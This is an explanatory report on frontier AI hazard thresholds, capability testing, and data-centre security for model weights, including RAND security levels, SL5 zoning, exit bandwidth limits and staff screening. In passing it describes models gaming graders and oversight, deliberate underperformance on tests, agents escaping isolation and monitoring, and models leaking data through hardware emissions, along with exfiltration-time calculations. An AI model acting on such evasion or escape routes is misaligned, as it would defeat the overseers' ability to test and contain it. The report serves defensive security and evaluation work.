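The table shortens definitions from OpenAI's framework and from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for known and new chemical or biological weapons.

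| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without people |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons |
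| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Produce working exploits for unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems without people, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
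| OpenAI Critical, AI research | Outperform human research scientists, or achieve a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress |

OpenAI measures a model's help for novices against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's CB-2 measures it against a world with the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore look more dangerous by OpenAI's comparison. In the last row of the table, doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If AI normally gains a factor of 3 a year from more compute and another factor of 3 from better methods, it gains a combined factor of 9 a year, so two years' progress is 9 × 9, or 81.

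Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026, saying the change would make it better track the threat. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that the earlier text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Yet the new version looks harder to meet, since a model could greatly help such a team without replacing its best specialist.

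Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Stelling and colleagues describe them as covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research and instrumental reasoning, the goal-directed thinking that a model might use to escape control. Each danger except instrumental reasoning has a single level, with no High or Critical step. The company links the levels to RAND's security levels and explains each link. It defines the levels by a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define that phrase.

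Ratings on these scales rose quickly. ChatGPT Agent reached High for biological weapons in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating, and moved Astra to Critical in September. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's weapons thresholds, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts substantial time. Companies typically hedge these decisions with words like "likely", mainly because of the tests.

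### Capability tests as measuring instruments

A capability evaluation measures the hazard of a model, as a dose meter measures the hazard of a radiation area. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its rules cover and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate more slowly to confirm or correct the result. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a single score.

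Testers often get less out of a model than a determined attacker would, since the attacker may have better tools, more time or an unpublished trick. This under-elicitation makes a dangerous model look safer than it is. OpenAI therefore treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Other companies' practice may be weaker. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's full ability, and gave five companies zero.

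The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails 500 times out of 500, the testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.6%. If the rate were 0.05%, well within that limit, an attacker who made 100,000 attempts would expect 50 successes.

A perfect score on a test shows that a model can do the hardest task in the set, but not how much more it could do. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a staged break-in with a hidden token to find. Three months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, according to Axios, so such an exercise may be useful for less than a year. By September 2026 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits.

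OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training (contamination), so it built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. The experts' tests were stronger evidence than the perfect score because they were not limited to a fixed list of tasks that the model could complete.

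The time horizons published by METR, a research organisation, have a similar problem. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks, so an assessor should read a value of 20 or 60 hours as "at least 16". Mistaking an instrument's upper limit for a measurement can be disastrous. At Chernobyl in 1986, most of the dosimeters the crew had to hand went no higher than about 3.6 roentgen an hour, while the true level in the worst places was thousands of times that.

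Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term metagaming for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, and oversight gaming for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI measures metagaming only where it appears in the model's written reasoning, so the count may be too low. The company also cautions that the absence of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings. Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond to deliberate underperformance by finding a method that overcomes it or by using a cautious upper estimate of what the model would score if it tried.

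### When the result is inconclusive

On 7 August 2026, with testing still under way, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened its controls at once and confirmed the rating 25 days later.

Choosing the higher category on incomplete evidence makes sense because rating a model too low would probably do more harm than rating it too high. Let *p* be the probability that the model belongs in the higher category, *L* the loss from rating it too low, and *C* the loss from rating it too high. The higher category is the better choice when *p* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *L* is 50 times *C*, the operator should choose the higher category at any probability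 above about 2%. Nobody knows *L* precisely for an AI model, but even if the ratio is only 10, the threshold is about 9%. Rating too high is also easier to correct, because an operator can relax strict controls later but cannot recover a stolen copy.

The precaution delayed Astra's release and parts of its development. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced stricter controls, paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them, and continued with the rest. The rating was not the only cause of the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face incident and the possible Critical rating as the reasons for strengthening safeguards.

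Developers can avoid some of the disruption of stopping work halfway by preparing safeguards early. In December 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity.

Precaution can also make the scale less useful. If every new model gets a perfect score on the old tests, every result is inconclusive, every model ends up in the top category, and the rating no longer distinguishes between them. Operators might also test less to avoid inconclusive results. To prevent this, the rules should treat an untested model like one with an inconclusive result. Each precautionary rating should also come with a test that could lower it and a date for running that test.

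### The case for numbers and the case for words

Many thresholds use words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", and outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has kept to them. To measure how much companies had promised, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and each was scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment). One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

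Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best practice found on each criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% in risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds.

The study also scored companies on containment thresholds, which define how well a company must protect a model's weights once the model reaches a given level. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for describing them in words, while OpenAI scored 10% because it did not state what protection would be sufficient. Ten of the twelve companies scored zero for quantifying them. Google DeepMind scored 50% for citing RAND's security levels, which seems generous, since those levels are defined by the attacker to be stopped and include no measured quantity. Scores for safeguards against misuse were little better, and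 no company set a measurable target, such as keeping successful attempts to bypass refusals below 1%.

These scores have limits. The researchers read documents and did not inspect companies, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. The criteria come from a framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the assessment. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

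Developers have a reasonable case for rating hazard in words rather than numbers. Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe, and concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as one. Astra's perfect score supports this, because a threshold tied to ExploitBench would have been useless within months of a model reaching 100%. Feakins and colleagues add that safety engineers also accept qualitative arguments, and that many of the field's quantitative methods may not suit systems as unpredictable as frontier AI.

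The argument against words is that a company can reinterpret them, or drop an inconvenient number without anyone noticing. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. This does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but only people who had kept the draft could see the change.

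The developers' case for using words instead of numbers is much stronger for capability than for containment. Nobody has a settled unit for a model's ability to attack computers, but engineers can already count the people who have access to a file and measure how fast data can leave a building. A company can reasonably describe a model's capability in words and still report these containment figures.

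### Three assets, separately and together

Suppose an operator has three assets on one network. The first is a frontier checkpoint with its safeguards removed. The second is a small model distilled from it, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The third is an idle cluster of 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The test results below are invented, and the ratings use OpenAI's cybersecurity levels.

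| Asset or combination | Main evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier checkpoint | Working exploits for 4 of 10 hardened targets | Critical, as a precaution |
| Distilled model | Automates attacks on ordinary targets, but fails all 500 attempts on hardened ones | High |
| Idle cluster | Could train a large model in about a month | Below High |
| Distilled model and cluster | Could make 100,000 attempts a day | Critical, as a precaution |
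| Checkpoint and cluster | Could run 625 copies at once | Critical |

The checkpoint's rating depends on whether 4 of 10 targets count as "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's definition gives no number. The assessor therefore chooses the higher category and arranges more tests. The model's released version gets the same rating because the assessor disregards safeguards.

By the rule of thumb, the distilled model took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the European threshold, so a rule based on compute alone would not cover it. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model distilled from one that it rated below High. This model's parent is well above that level, so the assessor tests the distilled model separately and finds that it reaches High.

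If each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work, the cluster delivers 4 × 10^18 operations a second. It would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 in 289 days. The cluster on its own rates below High because it holds no model and someone would probably notice a hijacking within that time.

The distilled model and the cluster are more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose the model's true success rate against hardened targets is 1 in 2,000. A test of 500 attempts would produce no successes almost four times out of five. One accelerator making 10 attempts a day would need about 200 days for a single success, but the whole cluster would expect 50 a day. Those successes might all exploit the same few easy flaws, in which case the danger is much smaller. The assessor can check this quickly, because the cluster could run 10,000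 more attempts in under two and a half hours. Until someone runs them, the assessor should rate the pair Critical.

DOE rates a mixture of radioactive materials by dividing the amount of each isotope by its threshold quantity and adding the results. Addition works poorly for a model and a cluster, because the cluster multiplies what the model can do. If one copy of the frontier checkpoint needs 16 accelerators, the cluster can run 625 copies. An intruder who reaches both can use the model where it is, so limiting how fast data leaves the building does not protect against this.

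Abilities can also combine within one model. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber ability that can also work for long periods without direction might get past the isolation and monitoring meant to contain it, which would weaken the company's defence against every other danger. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how a model is deployed as well as on its ability. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The same model could therefore cross this threshold in some deployments but not others.

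Twenty assets form more than a million possible combinations, so nobody can rate them all. The operator can instead group everything that one intruder or one AI agent could reach after crossing a single boundary, and rate the group as one asset. In the example, moving the cluster to a separate network would let the distilled model and the cluster keep their own lower ratings. The boundary between them would have to block the transfer of the distilled model, a file of only about 16 gigabytes.

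## Choosing a security level and dividing the data centre into zones

A hazard rating describes how much harm an asset could do. Before building anything, the operator also needs to decide how capable an intruder the building should stop, since a lock that stops a burglar may not delay an intelligence agency for long. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the strongest attack it should stop.

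### RAND's five levels

RAND grades operations rather than attackers. Each of its five grades, called "operational capacities", reflects the money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access behind an attack. The same intelligence agency might therefore fall into different grades if it runs a routine operation against one company and a top-priority operation against another.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Main measures added |
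|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, and untargeted attacks by experienced hackers | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, best-effort encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights, interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
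| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output, hardware protection of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers only, eight independent layers |

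Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Layers count as independent only if one failure cannot defeat two of them, so two firewalls from the same manufacturer may count as one layer. According to the talk *Security*, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, so some companies would have to change their habits to meet even the SL2 rule about servers.

To assign countermeasures to security levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They range from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover, and include a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. With the experts' help, RAND scored how feasible each vector is for each operational capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then generally placed the countermeasure for a vector at the lowest security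 level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker capacities and more than 1 for states. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may have nothing in place against those eight.

The scores describe a single operation against an average technology company, and the chance of a breach rises with repeated attempts. If one operation has a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds. The scores may also be too low, because most attacks by states never become public. RAND adds that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, guarding a server well does little to protect the weights if someone left an older copy on a test machine.

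RAND calls its lists benchmarks and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They also go out of date, because the scores in RAND's 2024 study reflect what attackers could do at that time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led that study, expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources of their own. The measures needed to meet a level can therefore grow while its definition stays the same, so an operator claiming SL3 should say which year's attackers it has in mind.

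The 2024 levels cover only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) adds five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and know-how that make models better, and lists 44 attack vectors. An insight has no single file to lock up, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen may reveal it. The main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, in which few people know the whole of anything. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary company practice, and ISL3 adds formal classification. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

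### From a hazard rating to a level

An operator cannot choose a level from either set alone, because RAND does not specify what security a given model needs, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let organisations decide which insights deserve protection. The operator therefore has to connect the hazard rating to an attacker.

For each asset, the operator can ask who would do serious harm with it and how much effort they would spend to get it. The three assets in the previous section's worked example might be assessed as follows. This mapping is an illustration, and no standard prescribes it.

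| Asset | Hazard rating | Attacker to plan for | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle cluster | Below High | Opportunists looking for free computing | SL2 |
| Distilled model | High | A crime syndicate or a bribed employee | SL3 |
| Frontier checkpoint | Critical, as a precaution | A state intelligence agency | SL4, or SL5 if a state would make it a top priority |

The choice of a level also defines which attackers the operator does not expect to stop. A state could probably steal the distilled model from an SL3 building, and whoever signs off on SL3 accepts that risk. Only the general network and staff measures apply to the cluster, because it holds no weights. If the operator connects the cluster to the distilled model, the two together are rated Critical and SL3 is no longer enough.

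The same model may need different security arrangements in different places. RAND treated training, research, internal use, public access and installation at a customer's site as separate environments. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) likewise fits safeguards to each phase of a system's life.

Hazard ratings can rise faster than an operator can build a data centre. OpenAI went from its first High rating for cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months, while shielded rooms and specialised chips take years to plan. The operator should therefore choose a security level for the models it expects to hold when the building opens. RAND generally advises companies to make one level work well before paying for the next, but it advises those that must climb several levels within a few years to start the slow measures early, alongside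 the basic ones.

By this measure, the leading companies are behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts their security at roughly SL3, consistent with unconfirmed press reports of "at or just below" that level. If that is right, a model rated Critical is protected by defences designed to stop criminals and disgruntled staff. The security levels cover theft but not misuse.

### Whether SL5 is attainable and worth the cost

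RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the opponent as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work. They might spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and could use access that a state has built up over decades.

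In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed disagreed more about the top two levels than about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority.

Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators can build SL5 facilities now, with proven technology. The proposal covers only inference (running a finished model) and depends on strict internal partitions. One-way data diodes connect the partitions, and engineers prove mathematically that the protocols between them behave as specified. The change of view since 2024 is smaller than it looks, because the design requires fixed software, few outside connections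 and few people entering, and a research group could hardly work that way. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim has not yet been tested in a working building.

Thiergart and colleagues want to bring training and research up to SL5, which is a harder goal. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies and data centre operators. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The task force doubts that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, but lists this as an open question.

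RAND found that the most controversial measures were those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to the low tens of people, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would ease this conflict, because most researchers need to run experiments on a model but don't need to read the whole weight file.

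Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose models are close to automating AI research. They argue that at that stage, more of a model's value comes from work inside the company than from sales to customers, and states have more reason to steal it. The argument is reasonable, but it also means that SL5 would slow down the research whose value is supposed to justify it. The size of the slowdown is unknown because no frontier laboratory has published results from working under these rules.

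The task force avoids part of the problem by separating preparation from use. It wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company would pay early for rooms, chips and staff procedures, but accept the daily restrictions only when a model justified them. This seems the better approach for a company that is unsure how dangerous its next model will be, although the company still has to commit to the building years ahead.

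### Zones by function

After choosing a security level, the operator needs a floor plan. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) offers one based on what each part of the data centre does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in July 2026 as an initial public draft, SP 800-239, and took comments until 25 September, so the details may change. Private organisations may use it voluntarily.

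The plan divides the data centre into four zones. A customer's question arrives in the access zone, where an AI gateway checks who sent it, records it and passes it to a suitable server. In the computing zone, accelerators holding the weights in fast memory compute the answer, and may use documents from the data storage zone. Administrators run and watch all of this from the management zone, which also monitors for unusual behaviour.

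Guo and Tomlinson adapted the plan from one for scientific supercomputers. The access zone is more exposed in an AI data centre because it admits a stream of outside requests and handles data going to and from other organisations. For some high-security sites, they suggest limiting how fast data can pass through the gateways.

The management zone is easy to underrate because it may hold no weights. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely, whatever state the main operating system is in. These controllers connect to the management zone over their own network, so an intruder in the zone may have a way into every machine that holds weights.

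Sharing accelerators between customers creates another problem that a map of functions does not show. If the operator does not clear an accelerator's memory properly between jobs, one customer could read what another left behind. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders.

The draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff, which NIST is covering in separate work. Its zones are most useful for helping an operator list every machine and connection, but two machines in the same zone can pose very different hazards. A storage zone might hold both a frontier checkpoint and a collection of public web pages.

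### Zones by sensitivity

Thiergart and colleagues instead divide the site by what an intruder could reach. Version 0.1 of their standard dates from March 2026. An unofficial copy includes an update dated 4 June but has the same version number, so anyone who claims to follow the standard should give both the version and the date.

A Black Zone has no network path to protected information. A Red Zone is a hardened area where people and machines may handle protected information, and any system with network access to that information must be in one. The same building can contain both. Weight enclaves are areas within the Red Zones that hold the restricted weights and the systems that must read them directly. This resembles the nested areas used for nuclear material, where the most attractive items are behind the most boundaries.

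The Red Zones together house one private network, which may link several sites, including offices away from the data centre. This network contains a smaller one, called an enclave, for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings. Only tested and signed code may run in the enclave. Experiments that the model writes and runs go in confined environments outside the enclave. An experiment that goes wrong is still in a Red Zone, but it has no direct access to the weights.

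The rooms follow part of ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for rooms that hold the most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and there are no windows unless the safety code requires them. People enter through a small lobby with interlocking doors that stop a stranger from following a staff member inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is outside approved containers, and within 15 if it is locked inside them.

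An operator can use NIST's zones to take the inventory and then place each item according to its sensitivity. The table applies the standard's rules to NIST's functions. The last row is an inference based on what management controllers can do to their servers.

| Function | Item | Place in the SL5 layout |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Training or running the restricted model | Weight enclave |
| Computing | Experiments written by the model | Red Zone, outside the enclave |
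| Storage | Restricted weights and checkpoints | Weight enclave |
| Storage | Data newly arrived from outside | Separate staging area |
| Access | Public gateway for less hazardous models | Black Zone |
| Management | Controllers of the enclave's servers | Weight enclave |

The enclave contains parts of the computing, storage and management functions. Drawing the strictest boundary around the computing zone alone would leave out the checkpoints and the controllers.

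### The enclave's boundary

The outermost protection is an air gap, meaning that the private network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves air-gapped, although an enclave exchanges code, questions and answers with the rest of the private network through a controlled interface. A surveyor should expect to find that connection and ask what limits it.

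Air gaps can fail, and RAND includes digital access to isolated networks among the attack vectors it identifies. Training data also has to enter the isolated network. Under the standard, the data first goes to the staging area, where software screens it for hidden attacks and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so bringing in data remains a weakness.

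Each enclave must fit in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, but it may not directly network those at different sites. Data too large for the exit limit travels on encrypted drives under guard. The standard does not yet specify whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks.

Working electronics give off faint radio waves from which a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data, and variations in power use can also reveal information. Red Zones therefore have radio shielding and filtered power, and the standard forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones there. Inside the enclave, the racks that process restricted weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. This extra shielding also guards against a model that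 sends messages by varying its hardware's emissions, which Thiergart and colleagues consider possible for advanced systems. They have not decided whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels.

Traffic on the private network between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so a flaw or hidden back door in one does not expose the data. When enclave traffic leaves a Red Zone, the cable also runs in hardened, alarmed conduit, even though the data is already encrypted. The standard also leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a leading state.

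The last part of the boundary is the exit bandwidth limit, a physical cap on how fast data can leave the enclave. It should hold even if an intruder has bypassed every other control undetected.

### How long a theft would take

The standard directs operators to calculate the cap from the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and sets no figure itself. If the weights take up 2 terabytes (1.6 × 10^13 bits) and the exit carries 1 megabit (10^6 bits) a second, the transfer takes 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 185 days. A thief who first compresses the file to a quarter of its size needs about 46 days. Storing each weight in 4 bits rather than 16 would achieve this, with some loss of quality.

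| Exit limit | 2 TB of weights | Compressed fourfold | 16 GB distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits a second | 1,852 days | 463 days | 15 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 36 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 4.6 days | 3.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 2 minutes |

These figures assume that the thief can use the exit's full capacity around the clock. In practice he would have to share it with legitimate traffic, and if he could hide in only a tenth of the capacity, the theft would take ten times as long. Other assumptions could make the estimate too long. The calculation allows for only one way out, so it would no longer apply if someone could use a forgotten maintenance line or carry the weights out on a drive. It also assumes that only one enclave holds the weights. If two do, a thief inside both can take half the file from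 each, which cuts the time from 46 days to 23.

The delay is useful only if someone discovers the theft before it is complete. A 46-day transfer does not protect an operator that would need 60 days to notice a leak. The operator can instead calculate the transfer limit from its own detection time. Suppose it is confident of catching a leak within 90 days and wants a safety factor of two. The compressed file, 4 × 10^12 bits, must then take at least 180 days to leave, so the transfer rate must be limited to about 257 kilobits a second.

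RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would barely disturb legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. Which view is right depends partly on what has to leave the enclave. If a token of text takes about four bytes, a link carrying 1 megabit per second can send about 31,000 tokens a second, ignoring overhead. That would serve about 600 people who each receive 50 tokens a second, which may be plenty for a research staff. A thousand AI agents working at the same speed would exceed the link's capacity.

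Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity. The enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending the answer, or combine many results into one. It could also send only the plan of an experiment, which a less capable model would carry out elsewhere in the Red Zone.

The standard states that the limit works only when the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. The distilled model in the table is too small to meet this condition. For its 16-gigabyte file to take 185 days to copy out, the exit would have to run at 8 kilobits a second, or about 250 tokens a second. Algorithmic insights are even smaller, and ten kilobytes of code would leave through the 1-megabit-a-second exit in under a tenth of a second.

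A thief could also steal the model's answers and use them to distil a model without obtaining the weights. Over the 185 days it takes to move 2 terabytes, the same exit could carry 500 billion tokens of output, a quarter of the training data for the distilled model in the example. The operator therefore has to control who receives the answers as well as how fast they leave.

### What the layout obstructs

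The 1-megabit-per-second exit limit most affects training across several sites. Machines training one model together each compute corrections to the weights, called gradients, and regularly exchange them. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, a full set of gradients is about as large as the weights, or 2 terabytes. One exchange through the exit would take 185 days. Even if engineers shrank the exchange a hundredfold, it would take nearly two days, and a training run needs a great many exchanges.

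Companies, however, are spreading training across sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres in different places with dedicated optical fibre so they can train a model together in near real time, which gets around the limits on power and cooling at any one site. They also warn that attackers could intercept traffic on these connections.

Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative alternative, in which couriers carry gradients between sites on encrypted drives once a day. One 2-terabyte drive a day moves as much data as a constant link of 185 megabits a second, far more than the exit allows, but the machines would have to work for a day without receiving data from the other sites. That might suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, but it would be a large departure from current practice. If the limit stands, a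 company that wants SL5 may need to put its whole training cluster in one place and find enough electricity for it there.

Selling access to the model is also difficult, because the public can't reach any part of the private network. RAND's 2024 benchmark made an exception to complete isolation for models in production and called for more research on how to serve customers at SL5. One option is the inference buildings RAND proposed in August 2026, for customers who can accept very limited connections.

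The difference would also affect researchers' daily work. The standard bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so someone studying a model's internals would need each code change tested and signed before running it there. Repairs would be slower too, because RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

### What the chips cannot yet do

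An accelerator normally takes instructions from a host, the ordinary computer it plugs into. For SL5, the accelerator should protect the weights even from a host that an attacker controls. The data should arrive encrypted, and the accelerator should block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything. It should encrypt the results before restoring that access. It should also encrypt what it sends to other accelerators, refuse unsigned code, prove its identity by attestation and resist tampering by someone who opens the case.

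Part of this exists as confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area of the hardware while the machine works on it. In 2024, most of RAND's experts considered it the natural next step, though it was not yet ready for production use. Guo and Tomlinson recommend it and say it isolates data even from the people who run the data centre.

Thiergart and colleagues are more sceptical of current products. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks still depend on a protected area in the host's processor, so the accelerator does not provide these protections by itself. Commercial suppliers also do not promise protection against physical attacks, although a state might well get someone into the building.

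No current chip prevents a composition attack either. The attacker takes operations that the operator has approved individually and runs them in an order that leaks data. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks the sequence of tasks, and the operator no longer has to trust the host's processor. Another approach merges many small operations into a few large ones and verifies that no combination of them can leak data. This would not require a new chip, but it could make the software much more complicated, and nobody yet knows whether it would work for training.

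Manufacturers have to build in the missing features before they finalise a chip's design, which happens years before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to write the requirements into purchase contracts while the design can still change, and to test a sample of the chips on arrival. Until such chips are available, an operator has to guard the hosts as strictly as the accelerators and count both as part of the enclave.

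## Admitting staff, software and AI agents to a zone

A weight enclave, the isolated network that holds restricted weights, needs people to repair it, software to run on it and, increasingly, AI agents to do research with it. The operator can check a person's history and read a program's code before running it, but it has to judge an AI agent mainly by its behaviour in tests, and the agent may behave differently afterwards. The operator should grant narrower permissions when it can learn less in advance.

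### Five levels for staff

Thiergart and colleagues propose that a company assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the access it gives to restricted models and critical infrastructure. Because the level is tied to the position, someone who changes positions may need a new check. The company would review the levels once a year and whenever a position's duties change.

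| Level | Checks and obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Also special rules for weight custodians, intensive monitoring, and restrictions after leaving the company |

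The disclosure form imitates the SF-86, the US government's long questionnaire for people who need a security clearance. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if monitoring turns up something worrying. The interval is only five months shorter at the top level than at the bottom, so the company has to rely on monitoring to notice a change in someone's circumstances. *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021), a British government framework from the Industry Security Assurance Centre, likewise treats screening as one part of a programme that also includes monitoring, investigation and work on security culture.

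Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone, the hardened area around the private network, without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting technicians, must be accompanied throughout by a SenL-5 staff member, and the company logs what they do. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, also requires clearances for unescorted access to Top Secret areas and considers recording escorted visits standard practice.

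Taken literally, the escort rule leaves little use for the middle levels. Red Zones include researchers' offices as well as server rooms, so anyone with a desk on the private network would need either the highest clearance or an escort all day. A later wording, in an unofficial copy of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, refers instead to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which would cover far fewer people and be more workable.

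### Two people for one action

The two-person rule can apply to a place or to an action. When it applies to a place, two authorised people must be there at the same time. Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* (2026) describes a door that opens only for two people with separate cards, keys or PINs. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times.

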